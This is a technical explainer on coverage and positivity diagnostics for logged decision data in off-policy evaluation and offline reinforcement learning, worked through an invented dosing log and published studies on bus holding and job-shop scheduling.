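# Action-support and coverage diagnostics for logged decision data, and their limits as evidence for deployment

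## What does it mean for logged data to cover a new policy?

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a decision rule would perform, using only records of decisions that another rule made. Companies use it for recommendation engines and advertising, and medical researchers use it for treatment rules, because trying an unproven rule on customers costs money and trying one on patients can harm them. The estimate depends on whether the records contain decisions like those the new rule would make. Analysts check this with coverage diagnostics, which include simple counts, distances between records, and statistics of the weights that evaluation methods place on past outcomes.

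A *policy* is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation, or *state*. It may put all the probability on one action. The *log*, which some papers call a replay dataset, is a fixed record of past decisions. For each decision, it contains the state, the action taken, the reward (a number that scores the outcome) and, where decisions follow one another, the next state. The *logging policy*, or behaviour policy, is the policy that chose those actions. It may be a program with known probabilities. In a hospital, it is the combined, unwritten habits of many clinicians, so an analyst has to estimate it.

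The *target policy* is the new rule under study. Often an algorithm has learned it from the same log without being able to test any actions, a setting known as offline reinforcement learning. Zhao (2026) explains in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that most reinforcement learning for healthcare is offline because unsafe exploration on patients is unacceptable. Zhao also warns that a learned policy may recommend rare actions exactly where the data give it the least support.

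### A running example

The examples throughout use the following invented log of 1,000 decisions. Each patient receives one dose and has one outcome, so there is no next state. The numbers in brackets are shares within each row.

| | Low dose | Medium dose | High dose | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 560 (0.70) | 200 (0.25) | 40 (0.05) | 800 |
| Severe | 2 (0.01) | 38 (0.19) | 160 (0.80) | 200 |

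We assume that the logging probabilities equal these shares exactly, though in a real log the two would only be close. We also assume that the clinicians went by severity alone, and leave hidden confounders for later.

Target policy A gives mild patients the medium dose and severe patients the high dose, while target policy B gives everyone the low dose. Policy B matches the clinicians' most common choice for mild patients, and policy A matches common practice for severe patients. The clinicians gave severe patients the low dose, as policy B would, in only one case in a hundred.

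### Support, positivity and coverage

The logging policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi_0(a \mid s)$, and the target policy does so with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. The *support* is the set of state-action pairs with $\pi_0(a \mid s) > 0$. It includes all six cells of the table, even the one with two patients.

*Positivity*, also called overlap or common support, compares the two policies. In the form that Tamano (2025), in *DOLCE*, uses, it requires that

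$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \pi_0(a \mid s) > 0 \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

The condition concerns only the actions that the target policy might take. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues* (Ring and Schomaker, 2025) gives the example of a rule under which women receive 5 g of a drug and men receive 3 g. Evaluating this rule requires only that women had some chance of receiving 5 g and men had some chance of receiving 3 g. A log can therefore satisfy positivity for one policy and violate it for another. In the running example, the log satisfies positivity for both policies. If the clinicians had never given a severe patient the low dose, it would satisfy positivity only for policy A.

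Tamano defines the *unsupported set* as the actions with $\pi(a \mid s) > 0$ and $\pi_0(a \mid s) = 0$. A log collected under $\pi_0$ holds no information about the rewards of these actions, however long it is. Learning a policy usually requires broader coverage than evaluating a fixed one, because an algorithm that adjusts its policy step by step may put probability on any action along the way. Such methods therefore typically assume that the logging policy gives every action nonzero probability in every state.

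Positivity is a yes-or-no condition, and it treats a probability of 0.01 just like one of 0.80. *Coverage* is a matter of degree: how much logged data there is where the target policy will act. Theorists often express it as a bound on a ratio. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, a survey of offline reinforcement learning theory, defines single-policy coverage by a constant $C$ such that

$$\frac{P^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a,$$

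where $P^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often policy $\pi$ would reach the pair and $\mu(s,a)$ is how often the data source produces it. With finitely many states and actions, a finite $C$ requires only that the source sometimes produces every pair the policy reaches. How large $C$ is tells how thin the data are at the worst point. In one guarantee that Che reviews, which assumes rewards and transitions of a simple linear form, the bound on the error grows in proportion to $C$ and shrinks roughly with the square root of the amount of data. On that bound, a $C$ ten times larger takes about a hundred times more data to make good.

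A stricter version requires the same bound to hold for all policies at once. Che notes that this is hard to meet in a game like Go, where almost every position can be reached by some policy. Data spread evenly over all positions would satisfy the condition, but with a $C$ that grows with the number of positions. Covering one particular policy is therefore a much weaker requirement than covering all of them.

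Support also differs from coverage because it is a property of the logging policy, while the log is only a sample of that policy's decisions. Suppose the same clinicians treated another 200 severe patients, each with a 1% chance of receiving the low dose. The probability that none of them would receive it is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. In that case the cell would show zero, even though the support had not changed.

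### Actions that could not occur and actions that are merely missing

An empty cell can thus have two causes, which Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022) distinguish in *Positivity*. *Deterministic* positivity holds if, in the population, every relevant action has a probability of at least some $\epsilon > 0$ for every kind of person. *Stochastic* positivity holds if the observed frequencies in a particular sample are all above zero. A deterministic violation always produces a stochastic one, but a stochastic violation can also occur when a sample lacks an action that was possible in the population.

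Zivich and colleagues give an example that sorts people into four groups by two yes-or-no variables. In one group, all 15 people took the action under study. They describe two populations that fit this sample equally well. In the first, people of this type cannot go without the action. In the second, they go without it with probability 0.01, and the sample happened to include no one who did. Fifteen people from the second population would all take the action about 86% of the time, so this sample is only weak evidence for one population over the other. Telling them apart requires background knowledge of how people came to take the action.

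Deterministic and stochastic violations need different remedies. Zivich and colleagues treat a deterministic violation as a problem of identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not settle the answer. They treat a stochastic violation as a problem of estimability, meaning that such data could in principle give the answer but this sample does not. More data can fix a stochastic violation, but not completely if the state includes a continuous quantity such as exact age, because almost every exact combination of values is then missing from any finite log. For a deterministic violation, the analyst has to narrow the population, change the policy under study, or rely on a statistical model to fill the gap.

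Estimating the probabilities with a model can hide the gap, and whether it does can depend on a software setting. In the same example, a logistic regression that omits the interaction between the two variables produces usable probabilities for the problem group. A random forest, a more flexible method, gives nearly the same values if each of its end groups must hold at least ten people. If the minimum is five, it can return a probability of zero, which makes the estimator divide by zero.

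Researchers disagree about how often an action truly has zero probability. Tamano considers such zeros common in deployed systems, where logging policies often include hard eligibility rules. An advertising system may never show certain ads outside fixed criteria, and clinical guidelines may rule out a treatment for some patients. Ring and Schomaker argue that truly impossible treatments are extremely rare once the question itself makes sense, because even an illegal or contraindicated treatment might be given if people break the rules. They therefore consider most supposed deterministic violations to be very strong stochastic ones. Zivich and colleagues fall between these views, accepting that patients with a penicillin allergy sometimes get penicillin by mistake but still calling this case a structural violation.

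The two positions fit different logging policies. Ring and Schomaker are probably right about most hospital logs, because people make exceptions. A program with a hard-coded rule does not, so the actions it rules out have a probability of exactly zero. The dispute matters less to an analyst with one fixed log because, as Ring and Schomaker stress, both kinds of violation leave a lack of data where the estimate needs it. *Opportunities, challenges and future perspectives for target trial emulation in critical care* (Reep, Wils and Heunks, 2025) gives an example from intensive care. If no deeply sedated patient switches early from controlled to assisted ventilation, a comparison of early with late switching may be measuring the effect of sedation. This problem is the same whether early switching was forbidden for these patients or just never happened.

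### Extrapolation error

Gaps in the log are more damaging because learning methods fill them with estimates. Many of these methods fit a *value function* $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A neural network trained for this purpose outputs a number for any state-action pair, whether or not that pair was logged. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, introduced the term *extrapolation error* for the unrealistic values that result for unseen pairs.

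The error would be tolerable if it went up as often as down and stayed where it was. In Q-learning, a standard method, it does neither. The method updates its estimate for a logged pair towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the logged reward, $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards. To find the maximum, the algorithm evaluates every action at $s'$, including those that nobody ever took there. If the network overrates one of these, that action wins. If it underrates one, another action wins and the mistake has no effect. The inflated number then enters the target for the earlier pair, and from there the targets for pairs earlier still. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this backward spread as contamination of the other estimates. An agent that could act would try the overrated action, receive a poor reward and lower its estimate.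 With a fixed log no such correction ever comes.

The selection effect can occur with a single decision, even when no cell is empty. Suppose a severe patient recovers with probability 0.5 on the low dose and 0.7 on the high dose. There is a one in four chance that both of the low-dose patients in the log recover. Their average is then 1.0, while the average of the 160 high-dose patients stays near 0.7, so a learner that picks the dose with the highest average will give severe patients the low dose, as policy B does. If neither low-dose patient recovers, the learner picks the high dose and nobody notices the error in the low-dose average.

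Fujimoto and colleagues tested the sequential case on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained DDPG, an established algorithm for continuous actions, on three logs without letting it act. The first log held a million steps from an agent that explored with a lot of random noise. The second grew while another DDPG agent collected it, so both agents trained on the same data but only the collecting agent chose the actions. The third held a million steps from a trained expert. With each log, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that produced the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged.

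The second log is the most instructive because both agents used the same algorithm and data, yet the performance gap still appeared in every trial. On the expert's log, the offline agent overrated actions the expert would not have taken and soon began choosing them. The first log shows that variety does not guarantee coverage, since it was designed to contain a diverse set of states and actions and still fell short. Fujimoto and colleagues also name two causes besides absent data: a poor estimate of what follows an action when the log holds too few examples of it, and training that weights each state-action pair by its frequency in the log rather than under the new policy.

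These experiments date from 2018 and used an algorithm with no safeguards, but *SMAC* (2026) still names errors in value estimation as the main problem that offline methods try to overcome. Some methods keep the learned policy close to the logged actions. Pessimistic methods subtract a penalty from the value of rarely logged pairs. In the simplest setting that Che discusses, with separate counts for each pair, the penalty is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the count, so it is about nine times as large for a pair with two records as for a pair with 160.

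Neither approach implies that all extrapolation is wrong. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites 2024 work by Mao and colleagues in which a limited, controlled amount of extrapolation improved results. A learner that stays near the data can also still be wrong about cause and effect, a problem that Zhao notes conservative algorithms cannot repair.

### How often researchers check

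Positivity has received little attention in practice, although much depends on it. Smit, Krijthe and colleagues (2023), in *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, reviewed 79 studies of treatments that vary over time, from a literature search that ran to March 2023. Of these, 54 (68%) did not mention positivity, five (6%) mentioned it but reported no check for violations, and 20 (25%) reported some check. Eleven of those 20 did not name the assumption they were checking. Only 25 studies (32%) did not mention the assumption that the analysis had accounted for all confounders. The difference is a little odd, because data can partly test positivity but cannot test the assumption about confounders at all.

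The 31 reinforcement learning studies among the 79 in the review left the causal assumptions unmentioned more often than the rest. It also appears that none of them reported a positivity check. Smit and colleagues counted an inspection of the estimated weights as a check, and they found one in 20 of the 42 studies that used inverse-probability weighting, which weights each patient by one over the estimated probability of the treatment received. The total number of studies reporting a check, across all 79, was also 20.

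Those figures are old, and the newer evidence is less direct. *Causal clarity in statistical software* reports that authors almost always state the assumption about confounding but mention others, including positivity, less often. Ring and Schomaker (2025) call positivity essential and rarely discussed. Ren, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Implementation of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, examined 237 studies from 2017 to 2023 that tried to imitate a randomised trial with observational data, and found that 103 of them (43.5%) did not report all seven core components of the design. That finding concerns reporting in general, but it gives little reason to think the intensive-care studies were unusually careless.

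One exception is *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), which evaluates offline reinforcement learning for stroke treatment on a registry of 129,000 patients and reports the numbers from its positivity analysis. Zhao argues that coverage diagnostics should be routine and should be done before anyone optimises a policy, rather than left to the limitations section.

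## How is action coverage counted, and does it predict how a policy performs?

The simplest coverage checks are counts. They differ in how finely they divide the log, from one total per action to a separate total for each decision the target policy would make. A policy can look well covered under one division and poorly covered under another, so the choice of division matters as much as the resulting count.

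### Each action's share of the log

An analyst can start with each action's share of all logged decisions, called a marginal count because it ignores the state. In the running example of 1,000 records, the low dose makes up 56.2%, the medium dose 23.8% and the high dose 20.0%.

Policy B has higher overall coverage than policy A but almost no coverage among severe patients. It always gives the low dose, which agrees with 56.2% of the logged decisions, but 560 of those 562 matches are mild patients. Only 2 of the 200 severe patients received the low dose. Policy A agrees with 36% of the logged decisions, made up of the 200 mild patients on the medium dose and the 160 severe patients on the high dose.

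Marginal counts are still worth checking because a low total means that every state has few examples of the action. If an action occurs five times in the whole log, no state can contain more than five examples of it. A large total, however, doesn't guarantee that any particular state contains examples of the action.

### Distinct state-action pairs

A finer summary counts how many different state-action pairs occur at all. The best-known measure of this kind is State-Action Coverage, or SACo, which Schweighofer, Radler and colleagues (2022), in *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define as

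$$\text{SACo}(D) = \frac{u(D)}{u(D_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $u(D)$ is the number of distinct pairs in log $D$, and $D_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference log of the same size from the same environment. For the reference they used everything that a learning agent recorded during its own trial-and-error training, on the assumption that this log would be the most varied. Another log may still contain more distinct pairs, so SACo can exceed 1. An earlier workshop paper, by Schweighofer, Hofmarcher and colleagues, *Understanding the Effects of Dataset Characteristics on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also gives an absolute version, which divides by the number of all possible pairs. In many environments nobody can list them all, which is why the authors turned to a reference log.

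The measure comes from information theory. Schweighofer and colleagues call a policy exploratory if its interaction with the environment has high entropy, meaning that it spreads its experience over many different transitions. If the same action in the same state always has the same result, this reduces to the entropy of the state-action frequencies,

$$H = -\sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a) \log \rho(s,a),$$

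where $\rho(s,a)$ is the share of decisions that fall on the pair. Estimated from a log, $e^{H}$ acts as an effective number of pairs. It cannot exceed $u(D)$, and it equals $u(D)$ only if every pair is equally common. The running example has six distinct pairs but an effective number of about 3.3, because a few cells hold most of the patients.

SACo does not measure that unevenness. The two severe patients on the low dose add as much to $u(D)$ as the 560 mild ones, and a log of six patients, one per cell, would contain the same number of distinct pairs as the log of 1,000. SACo also has no term for the target policy, so it gives policies A and B the same score. According to the workshop paper, two logs with equal SACo may consist of completely different trajectories (recorded sequences of decisions), and SACo should be read alongside other measures.

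Storing every state-action pair from a very large log takes too much memory, so Schweighofer and colleagues used HyperLogLog, an algorithm that estimates the number of distinct items, typically to within 2% of the true count even for more than a billion items. Continuous states are harder to handle because nearly every row is a new pair, so any two logs of equal size will have a ratio close to 1. An analyst then has to round the values or use a measure based on distance.

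### Matches for each decision of the target policy

To check a particular policy, an analyst can take each decision it would make and count the logged decisions with the same state and action. Let $n(s,a)$ be that count, $p(s)$ the share of patients in state $s$, and $m$ the number of matches the analyst requires. The share of the policy's decisions that the log covers is then

$$\text{cov}_m(\pi) = \sum_s p(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \mathbf{1}[n(s,a) \ge m],$$

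where the last factor is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With $m = 30$, the log covers policy A for all patients, because its two cells hold 200 and 160 records. It covers policy B for 80%, the mild patients. The formula also handles policies that randomise: one that gave mild patients the low dose and split severe patients evenly between low and high would have a coverage of 90%.

The requirement of 30 is a convention, but it does affect how precise the estimate is. If half of severe patients recover on the low dose, a recovery rate estimated from 30 of them has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. With two patients, the standard error is about 35 points, which makes the estimate useless for choosing a dose.

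The choice of threshold can also change which policy looks better. Policy A has higher coverage at any threshold from 3 to 160. From 161 to 200 the two policies tie at 80%, and from 201 to 560 policy B still has 80% while policy A has none. That last result is perverse, since policy A's smallest cell holds 160 patients and policy B's holds two. Reporting the smallest count and the state where it occurs avoids this problem. Stating only "80% covered" also leaves out that the missing 20% are all the severe patients.

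A related check uses the logging probability instead of the count. It measures the share of the target policy's decisions for which $\pi_0(a \mid s)$ is below a threshold $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, this share is zero for policy A and 20% for policy B.

| Summary | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Logged decisions that agree with the policy | 36% | 56.2% |
| Distinct pairs in the log, out of six | 6 | 6 |
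| Fewest matches for any of its decisions | 160 | 2 |
| Decisions with at least 30 matches | 100% | 80% |
| Decisions with logging probability below 0.05 | 0% | 20% |

A log a hundred times larger would contain about 200 severe patients on the low dose, easily enough to pass the count check, but the probability that a severe patient receives the low dose would still be 0.01. The count is the better guide to how precisely this log can estimate the outcome in that cell. The probability helps with planning. To expect 30 severe patients on the low dose, the clinicians would have to treat 3,000 severe patients, or 15,000 patients in all.

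In a hospital log, the probability of an action is itself an estimate, and it is least reliable for rare actions, where it matters most. If the true probability that a severe patient receives the low dose is 0.01 and the log contains 200 severe patients, chance can leave none of them with the low dose and make the estimate zero. In about one such log in seven, at least four receive it, and the estimate is 0.02 or more. A threshold of 0.05 will flag the cell almost every time, but with a threshold of 0.01 or 0.02 the result depends largely on chance.

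### Merging states and widening bins

Every count depends on which states and actions the analyst treats as the same, and coarser groupings produce more matches from the same treatment records. If the analyst grouped mild and severe patients together, policy B would have 562 matches for every decision and 100% coverage. If the analyst instead combined low and medium doses into one "not high" bin, the number of matches for severe patients would rise from 2 to 40, which meets the requirement of 30.

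The extra matches can also make a wrong answer look precise. Suppose that on the low dose, mild patients recover with probability 0.9 and severe patients with probability 0.5. Policy B's true recovery rate is then $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82$. If mild and severe patients are merged, the estimate is the average over all 562 low-dose patients, nearly all of them mild, which is about 0.90. Its standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so the 8-point error is far larger than the analyst would expect from chance. In the "not high" bin, 38 of the 40 severe patients received the medium dose, so their average recovery rate is almost no evidence of how severe patients do on the low dose.

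Merging is harmless if the merged cases have the same outcomes, as doses of 5.0 and 5.1 mg presumably do. The argument for merging has to come from knowledge of the treatment, because merging improves the count whether or not the outcomes match. Describing states in more detail makes overlap harder to achieve because it soon empties the cells. Twenty yes-or-no features define over a million states, and 1,000 patients can occupy at most 1,000 of them.

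Merging states has the opposite effect on the counts used to compute SACo. Removing severity reduces the number of distinct state-action pairs from six to three. Schweighofer and colleagues prove that a coarser description never has higher transition entropy than the detailed one if it preserves the environment's rewards and dynamics. The ratio of the pair count to a reference count can still rise. If no severe patient had received the low dose, the log would contain five of the six possible pairs before merging and all three afterward.

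### A log of 3.28 million bus decisions

A large log can still contain few examples of a given action. In *Completion-Aware Cross-Fidelity Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Line Bus Holding*, Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) trained policies that decide how long a bus should wait at a stop, from 0 to 60 seconds, to keep buses from bunching. Their log has 3,284,718 rows from a traffic simulator. The bus does not wait in 80.2% of the rows, and it waits the full 60 seconds in only 2,145, about one in 1,530.

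A policy that never held a bus would match four-fifths of the actions in this log. But the controller that Zhang and colleagues finally tested includes a hand-written rule for holding buses. During a set middle period of the day, the rule holds a bus for the full 60 seconds if the bus is at most a quarter full, there is another bus ahead and none behind, and passengers are still arriving. These states account for 128,437 rows, or 3.9% of the log. Even if every 60-second hold in the log had happened in these states, fewer than 1.7% of those rows would contain one.

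In the same log, the number of matching rows depends on the width of the action bin. Of the rows that meet the rule's conditions, about 2,800 (2.17%) have holds of at least 40 seconds. The count rises to about 4,700 with a 30-second minimum and about 7,500 with a 20-second minimum. All three counts far exceed a requirement of 30 matches, but the conditions group together many situations that differ in the full state, which has 229 numbers.

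The rows are also not independent, because they come from 240 simulated episodes that reuse 30 combinations of traffic and passenger demand under eight logging policies. In about a million rows, no time passes before the next decision because several buses reach stops at the same moment. Zhang and colleagues therefore organise their statistical evidence by environment, not by row. Thirty matches from one simulated day are likewise weaker evidence than thirty from different days, so an analyst can also report how many separate episodes contain a match. Zhang and colleagues treat the 60-second rule as an operational addition outside the dense part of the log, and do not claim that the policy learned it from the data.

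### Coverage and performance across 150 datasets

If coverage matters for learning, algorithms should do better on logs that have more of it. Schweighofer and colleagues tested this in 2022 in six small environments: two classic control problems, two grid worlds and two simplified arcade games. They built logs in five ways:

- a policy that acts at random;
- a trained expert;
- a mixture of 80% random and 20% expert data;
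- an expert that acts at random 20% of the time;
- the full training record of a learning agent.

Five repetitions of each recipe in each environment gave 150 logs. They trained nine algorithms on every log, five times each, for 6,750 runs. Besides SACo, they measured *trajectory quality* (TQ), the average total reward in the log, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. Expert logs had the highest TQ and low SACo. Random and mixed logs had low TQ and higher SACo, and the training records were fairly high on both.

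Schweighofer and colleagues report clear correlations between performance and the two measures, but the pattern depended on the algorithm. Deep Q-networks, which learn values without being constrained to stay near the logged actions, needed high SACo to find a good policy, as one would expect from extrapolation error. Behavioural cloning, which imitates the logged decisions and ignores rewards, needed high TQ. Three algorithms that keep the learned policy close to the log did well if either measure was high, or if both were moderate.

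So SACo predicted performance for one family of algorithms but hardly at all for another. The study's design also limits what can be concluded from the correlations. The 150 logs came from 30 combinations of recipe and environment, so much of the variation in SACo is the difference between random and expert data, which differ in many other ways. The derivation of SACo assumes a deterministic environment, but the two arcade games contained some randomness. Schweighofer and colleagues scored each algorithm by its best policy from training, which they identified by running the policies in the environment, and someone who has only a log cannot do that.

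### Why scheduling may be different

Van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025), in *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, found that random data were the best to learn from in job-shop scheduling, the problem of assigning the steps of many jobs to machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible. On standard benchmarks, random data are usually the worst. They introduced an offline algorithm, CDQAC, that penalises high value estimates for unlogged actions, and trained it on four logs. One came from simple dispatching rules, such as serving the job with the most steps left, and another from a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of schedules by recombining them. The third combined these two, and the fourth consisted of random schedules.

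The table gives their results for the flexible version of the problem, in which a step can run on more than one machine. The gap is the percentage by which the learned policy's finishing time exceeds the best known time, so lower is better. The second gap column uses the best of 100 schedules sampled from the policy.

| Training log | Schedules per problem | SACo | TQ | Gap, one schedule | Gap, best of 100 |
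|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatching rules | 16 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 12.34% | 6.57% |
| Genetic algorithm | 200 | 2.96 | 0.89 | 13.06% | 6.43% |
| Both | 216 | 3.96 | 0.81 | 11.31% | 5.87% |
| Random | 100 | 7.70 | 0.58 | 10.68% | 5.86% |

Across these logs and other variants of the dispatching-rule log, the rank correlation between SACo and the gap was −0.946 ($p = 0.0006$). Trajectory quality (TQ) had no detectable correlation with the gap (0.157, $p = 0.711$). The genetic algorithm produced by far the best schedules, but its log was among the weakest for training.

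The strong correlation probably overstates how well SACo predicts performance. By the usual formula, the p-values correspond to only about eight datasets. A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the effect. SACo is almost twice as high for the random log as for the combined one, but the gap for the best of 100 schedules differs by only 0.01 percentage points. In a separate experiment that trained only on the smallest problems, single-schedule gaps for the four logs ranged from 11.61% to 11.94%, a spread no larger than the variation between training runs.

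Differences in log size also complicate comparisons of SACo scores, which van Remmerden and colleagues calculated relative to the dispatching-rule log. The random log has 6.25 times as many schedules as this reference, which may account for much of its score of 7.70. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the genetic algorithm's log is twice as long as the random log but contains less than half as many distinct pairs. In another test, they reduced the random log from 500 training problems to between 10 and 25, and performance hardly changed. That cut must have removed most of the distinct pairs, since each problem has its own jobs and processing times. The variety of choices within each problem may therefore help more than the total number of pairs.

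van Remmerden and colleagues give two reasons why scheduling may favour broad data. The reward after each step is the resulting increase in the finishing time, with a minus sign, so the rewards add up exactly to the quantity that matters and even a bad schedule shows what each choice cost. Every schedule also has the same number of steps, whoever makes it. A random player in an arcade game often loses early and never records the later stages, whereas a random scheduler always reaches the end. Bad choices in the log then help the algorithm tell actions that are poor from actions that are merely unobserved, and it can join good segments from different schedules into a better one.

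They tested both reasons by removing the conditions. When each schedule had a 10% chance of stopping at every step, the gap rose from 11.61% to 39.11% with the random log and from 11.92% to 27.41% with the dispatching-rule log. Replacing the negative rewards with a flat −1 also moved the random log from best to worst, at 20.48%. With a reward only at the end, the random log came last by 0.01 points, and it was not last when they took the best of 100 schedules. The first two changes support the explanation fairly well, but the third supports it only weakly.

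The choice of algorithm also mattered. Implicit Q-learning, which never evaluates unlogged actions when computing its training targets, did worst on the random log. As expected, behavioural cloning, which copies logged actions, did best on the genetic algorithm's log.

### A good log to learn from and a covered policy

Both studies examine whether a log is good to learn from. An analyst with a finished policy needs to know whether the log contains enough decisions like the ones that policy will make, which SACo does not measure. An expert's log may have low SACo and still cover a policy that imitates the expert closely. A log with high SACo may have its only gap where the new policy will act. The correlations hold across logs, so they give no reason to think that a policy trained on a log with high SACo stays within the well-covered part of it.

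The scheduling study's measure of local support density comes closer to the analyst's question. For each problem, van Remmerden and colleagues took the best of 1,000 schedules sampled from a policy and measured how far its steps were from the ten most similar steps in the log, using a neural network's internal representation to define similarity. Greater distance went with a larger gap, as expected, but the correlation of 0.578 was not significant ($p = 0.14$). The average distances for the four logs ranged only from 0.029 to 0.033, with standard deviations of around 0.01, so there was little variation to detect. The measure also describes the data around a near-optimal schedule, not around the decisions of the policy under test.

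Match counts do describe the finished policy, but they predict how precisely the log can estimate its results, not whether those results will be good. With 160 severe patients on the high dose, an analyst could measure a harmful effect of policy A as readily as a helpful one. A policy with thin coverage can also perform well. Zhang and colleagues ran new simulations of their bus controller with and without the final 60-second rule, which had little support in the log. The rule reduced passengers' weighted waiting and travel time by 3.7% on average and raised the share of completed journeys, and both improvements appeared in all ten independent sets of simulations. The new simulations were needed because the log had too few long holds in the relevant states to measure the rule's effect.

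## How does nearest-neighbour support work?

In a nearest-neighbour check, the analyst finds the closest logged pairs to each state-action pair that the target policy would produce, and records how far away they are. The check uses distance because a patient with a severity score of 0.31 and a dose of 5.1 mg may have no exact match in a million records, but dozens of close ones. Wide bins also group similar cases, but a bin from 5 to 10 mg puts 5.01 mg together with 9.99 mg and separates it from 4.99 mg.

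### The algorithm

1. Put all state features and actions on a common scale, for example by dividing each by its standard deviation in the log. Otherwise, recording doses in milligrams instead of grams would make differences in dose count a thousand times as much.
2. Choose a distance between state-action pairs. A common choice is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance over all features together.
3. For each state in the log, take the action that the target policy would choose there. Find the $k$ closest logged pairs, leaving out the trajectory that the state came from, and average their distances.
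4. Calculate the same average for the logged pairs themselves, again searching only other trajectories. This shows which distances are normal for the log.
5. Set a threshold at a high percentile of the log's own distances, such as the 95th. Report the share of the target policy's decisions beyond it and the states where they occur.

With Euclidean distance, the score for a proposed pair is

$$d_k(s,a) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k(s,a)} \sqrt{\lVert s - s_i\rVert^2 + \lVert a - a_i\rVert^2},$$

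where $N_k(s,a)$ is the set of the $k$ closest logged pairs from other trajectories.

The analyst has to leave out whole trajectories because consecutive rows are nearly identical. If a monitor records a patient every second, the closest row to any reading is usually the same patient one second earlier. Leaving out only the row itself would make the distances within the log tiny, and a threshold based on them would flag almost every new decision. In step 3, the same mistake makes the check too lenient, because the state being tested is already in the log and its own trajectory supplies a neighbour with the same state, however unusual that state is. The procedure also covers only logged states, so states that only the new policy reaches need separate treatment.

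About 5% of the log's own pairs lie beyond a 95th-percentile threshold by construction. A policy that behaved exactly like the clinicians would also have about 5% of its decisions beyond it, so the analyst should compare a policy's percentage with 5%, not zero.

In the running example, let severity be 0 for mild and 1 for severe, and let the doses be 0, 1 and 2, without scaling. With $k = 5$, all but two logged patients have at least five others in the same cell, so the threshold is zero. All of policy A's decisions score zero, as do policy B's decisions for mild patients. But a severe patient on the low dose has at most two exact matches. The other neighbours are at distance 1, so the average distance over all five is at least 0.6. The check flags 20% of policy B's decisions, all for severe patients.

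With $k = 1$, it flags none of them, because one other severe patient on the low dose is enough to make the distance zero. That neighbour also provides only one noisy outcome. A larger $k$ averages over more outcomes but includes less similar patients. With $k = 30$, at least 28 of the neighbours would differ in severity or dose. Reporting the distances to both the first and the thirtieth neighbour shows this trade-off.

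Searching a large log row by row is slow. *Policy Regularization with Dataset Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ran, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a KD-tree, an index that divides the data into regions so that a search can skip most of them. The average search time then grows with the number of features multiplied by the logarithm of the number of rows.

### Action-only, joint and state-conditioned distance

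Suppose the state is a standardised severity score and the action is a standardised dose. The target policy would give a patient with severity 0 a dose of 1.0. The log contains two patients. One had severity 0.1 and received a dose of 0.2, and the other had severity 2.0 and received a dose of 1.0.

| Distance | To (0.1, 0.2) | To (2.0, 1.0) | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
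| Joint | 0.81 | 2.00 | 0.81 |
| Joint, action axis shrunk tenfold | 0.13 | 2.00 | 0.13 |
| Joint, state axis shrunk tenfold | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Action, among states within 0.5 | 0.80 | not compared | 0.80 |

Action-only distance is zero because someone in the log received the same dose, although that patient was much more severely ill. This distance has the same weakness as a marginal count. In the running example, policy B's low dose would be at distance zero for every patient. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) includes code for an action-only score that averages the distances to the five nearest logged actions, with a comment advising the use of state-conditioned coverage in real systems.

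Joint distance includes the state, but its result depends on how much a difference in state counts relative to a difference in action. Ran and colleagues set this explicitly with a weight $\beta$:

$$d^{\beta}_{D}(s,a) = \min_{(\hat s, \hat a) \in D} \sqrt{\beta^2 \lVert s - \hat s\rVert^2 + \lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2}.$$

As $\beta$ approaches zero, this becomes the action-only distance. In the two-patient log, the severely ill patient becomes the nearest neighbour once $\beta$ falls below about 0.4. If $\beta$ is very large, the nearest neighbour is the row with the closest state, whatever its action.

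The result still depends on how the axes are scaled when it is compared with distances inside the log. Suppose the threshold is the log's own 95th-percentile distance, which is 0.5 and comes almost entirely from differences in severity. Shrinking the dose axis tenfold barely changes the threshold, but the proposed decision's distance falls from 0.81, which the check flags, to 0.13, which passes, even though the patient and the logged evidence are the same.

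Ran and colleagues used their distance to train policies, pulling each proposed action towards the action in the nearest logged pair. On a log from the simulated robot Hopper, $\beta$ values of 1, 2 and 5 worked well, while 0.1 and 1,000 worked poorly. The usable range was wide, but finding it required test runs in the simulator.

Joint distance can also hide an unusual action when the state has many features. Each state in the bus log from the previous section has 229 numbers. If each number differs from the nearest row's by half a standard deviation, the state distance is about 7.6. A waiting time three standard deviations from that row's would raise the joint distance only to 8.1. Dividing the squared state distance by the number of features would give the action more influence, but that is also a choice about what counts as similar.

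State-conditioned distance handles state and action differences in two steps instead of adding them together. The analyst first selects logged states similar to the one under test, then compares actions only within that group. This requires a similarity cut-off, and some states may have no logged neighbours within it. The report should list those states separately because they have no action distance.

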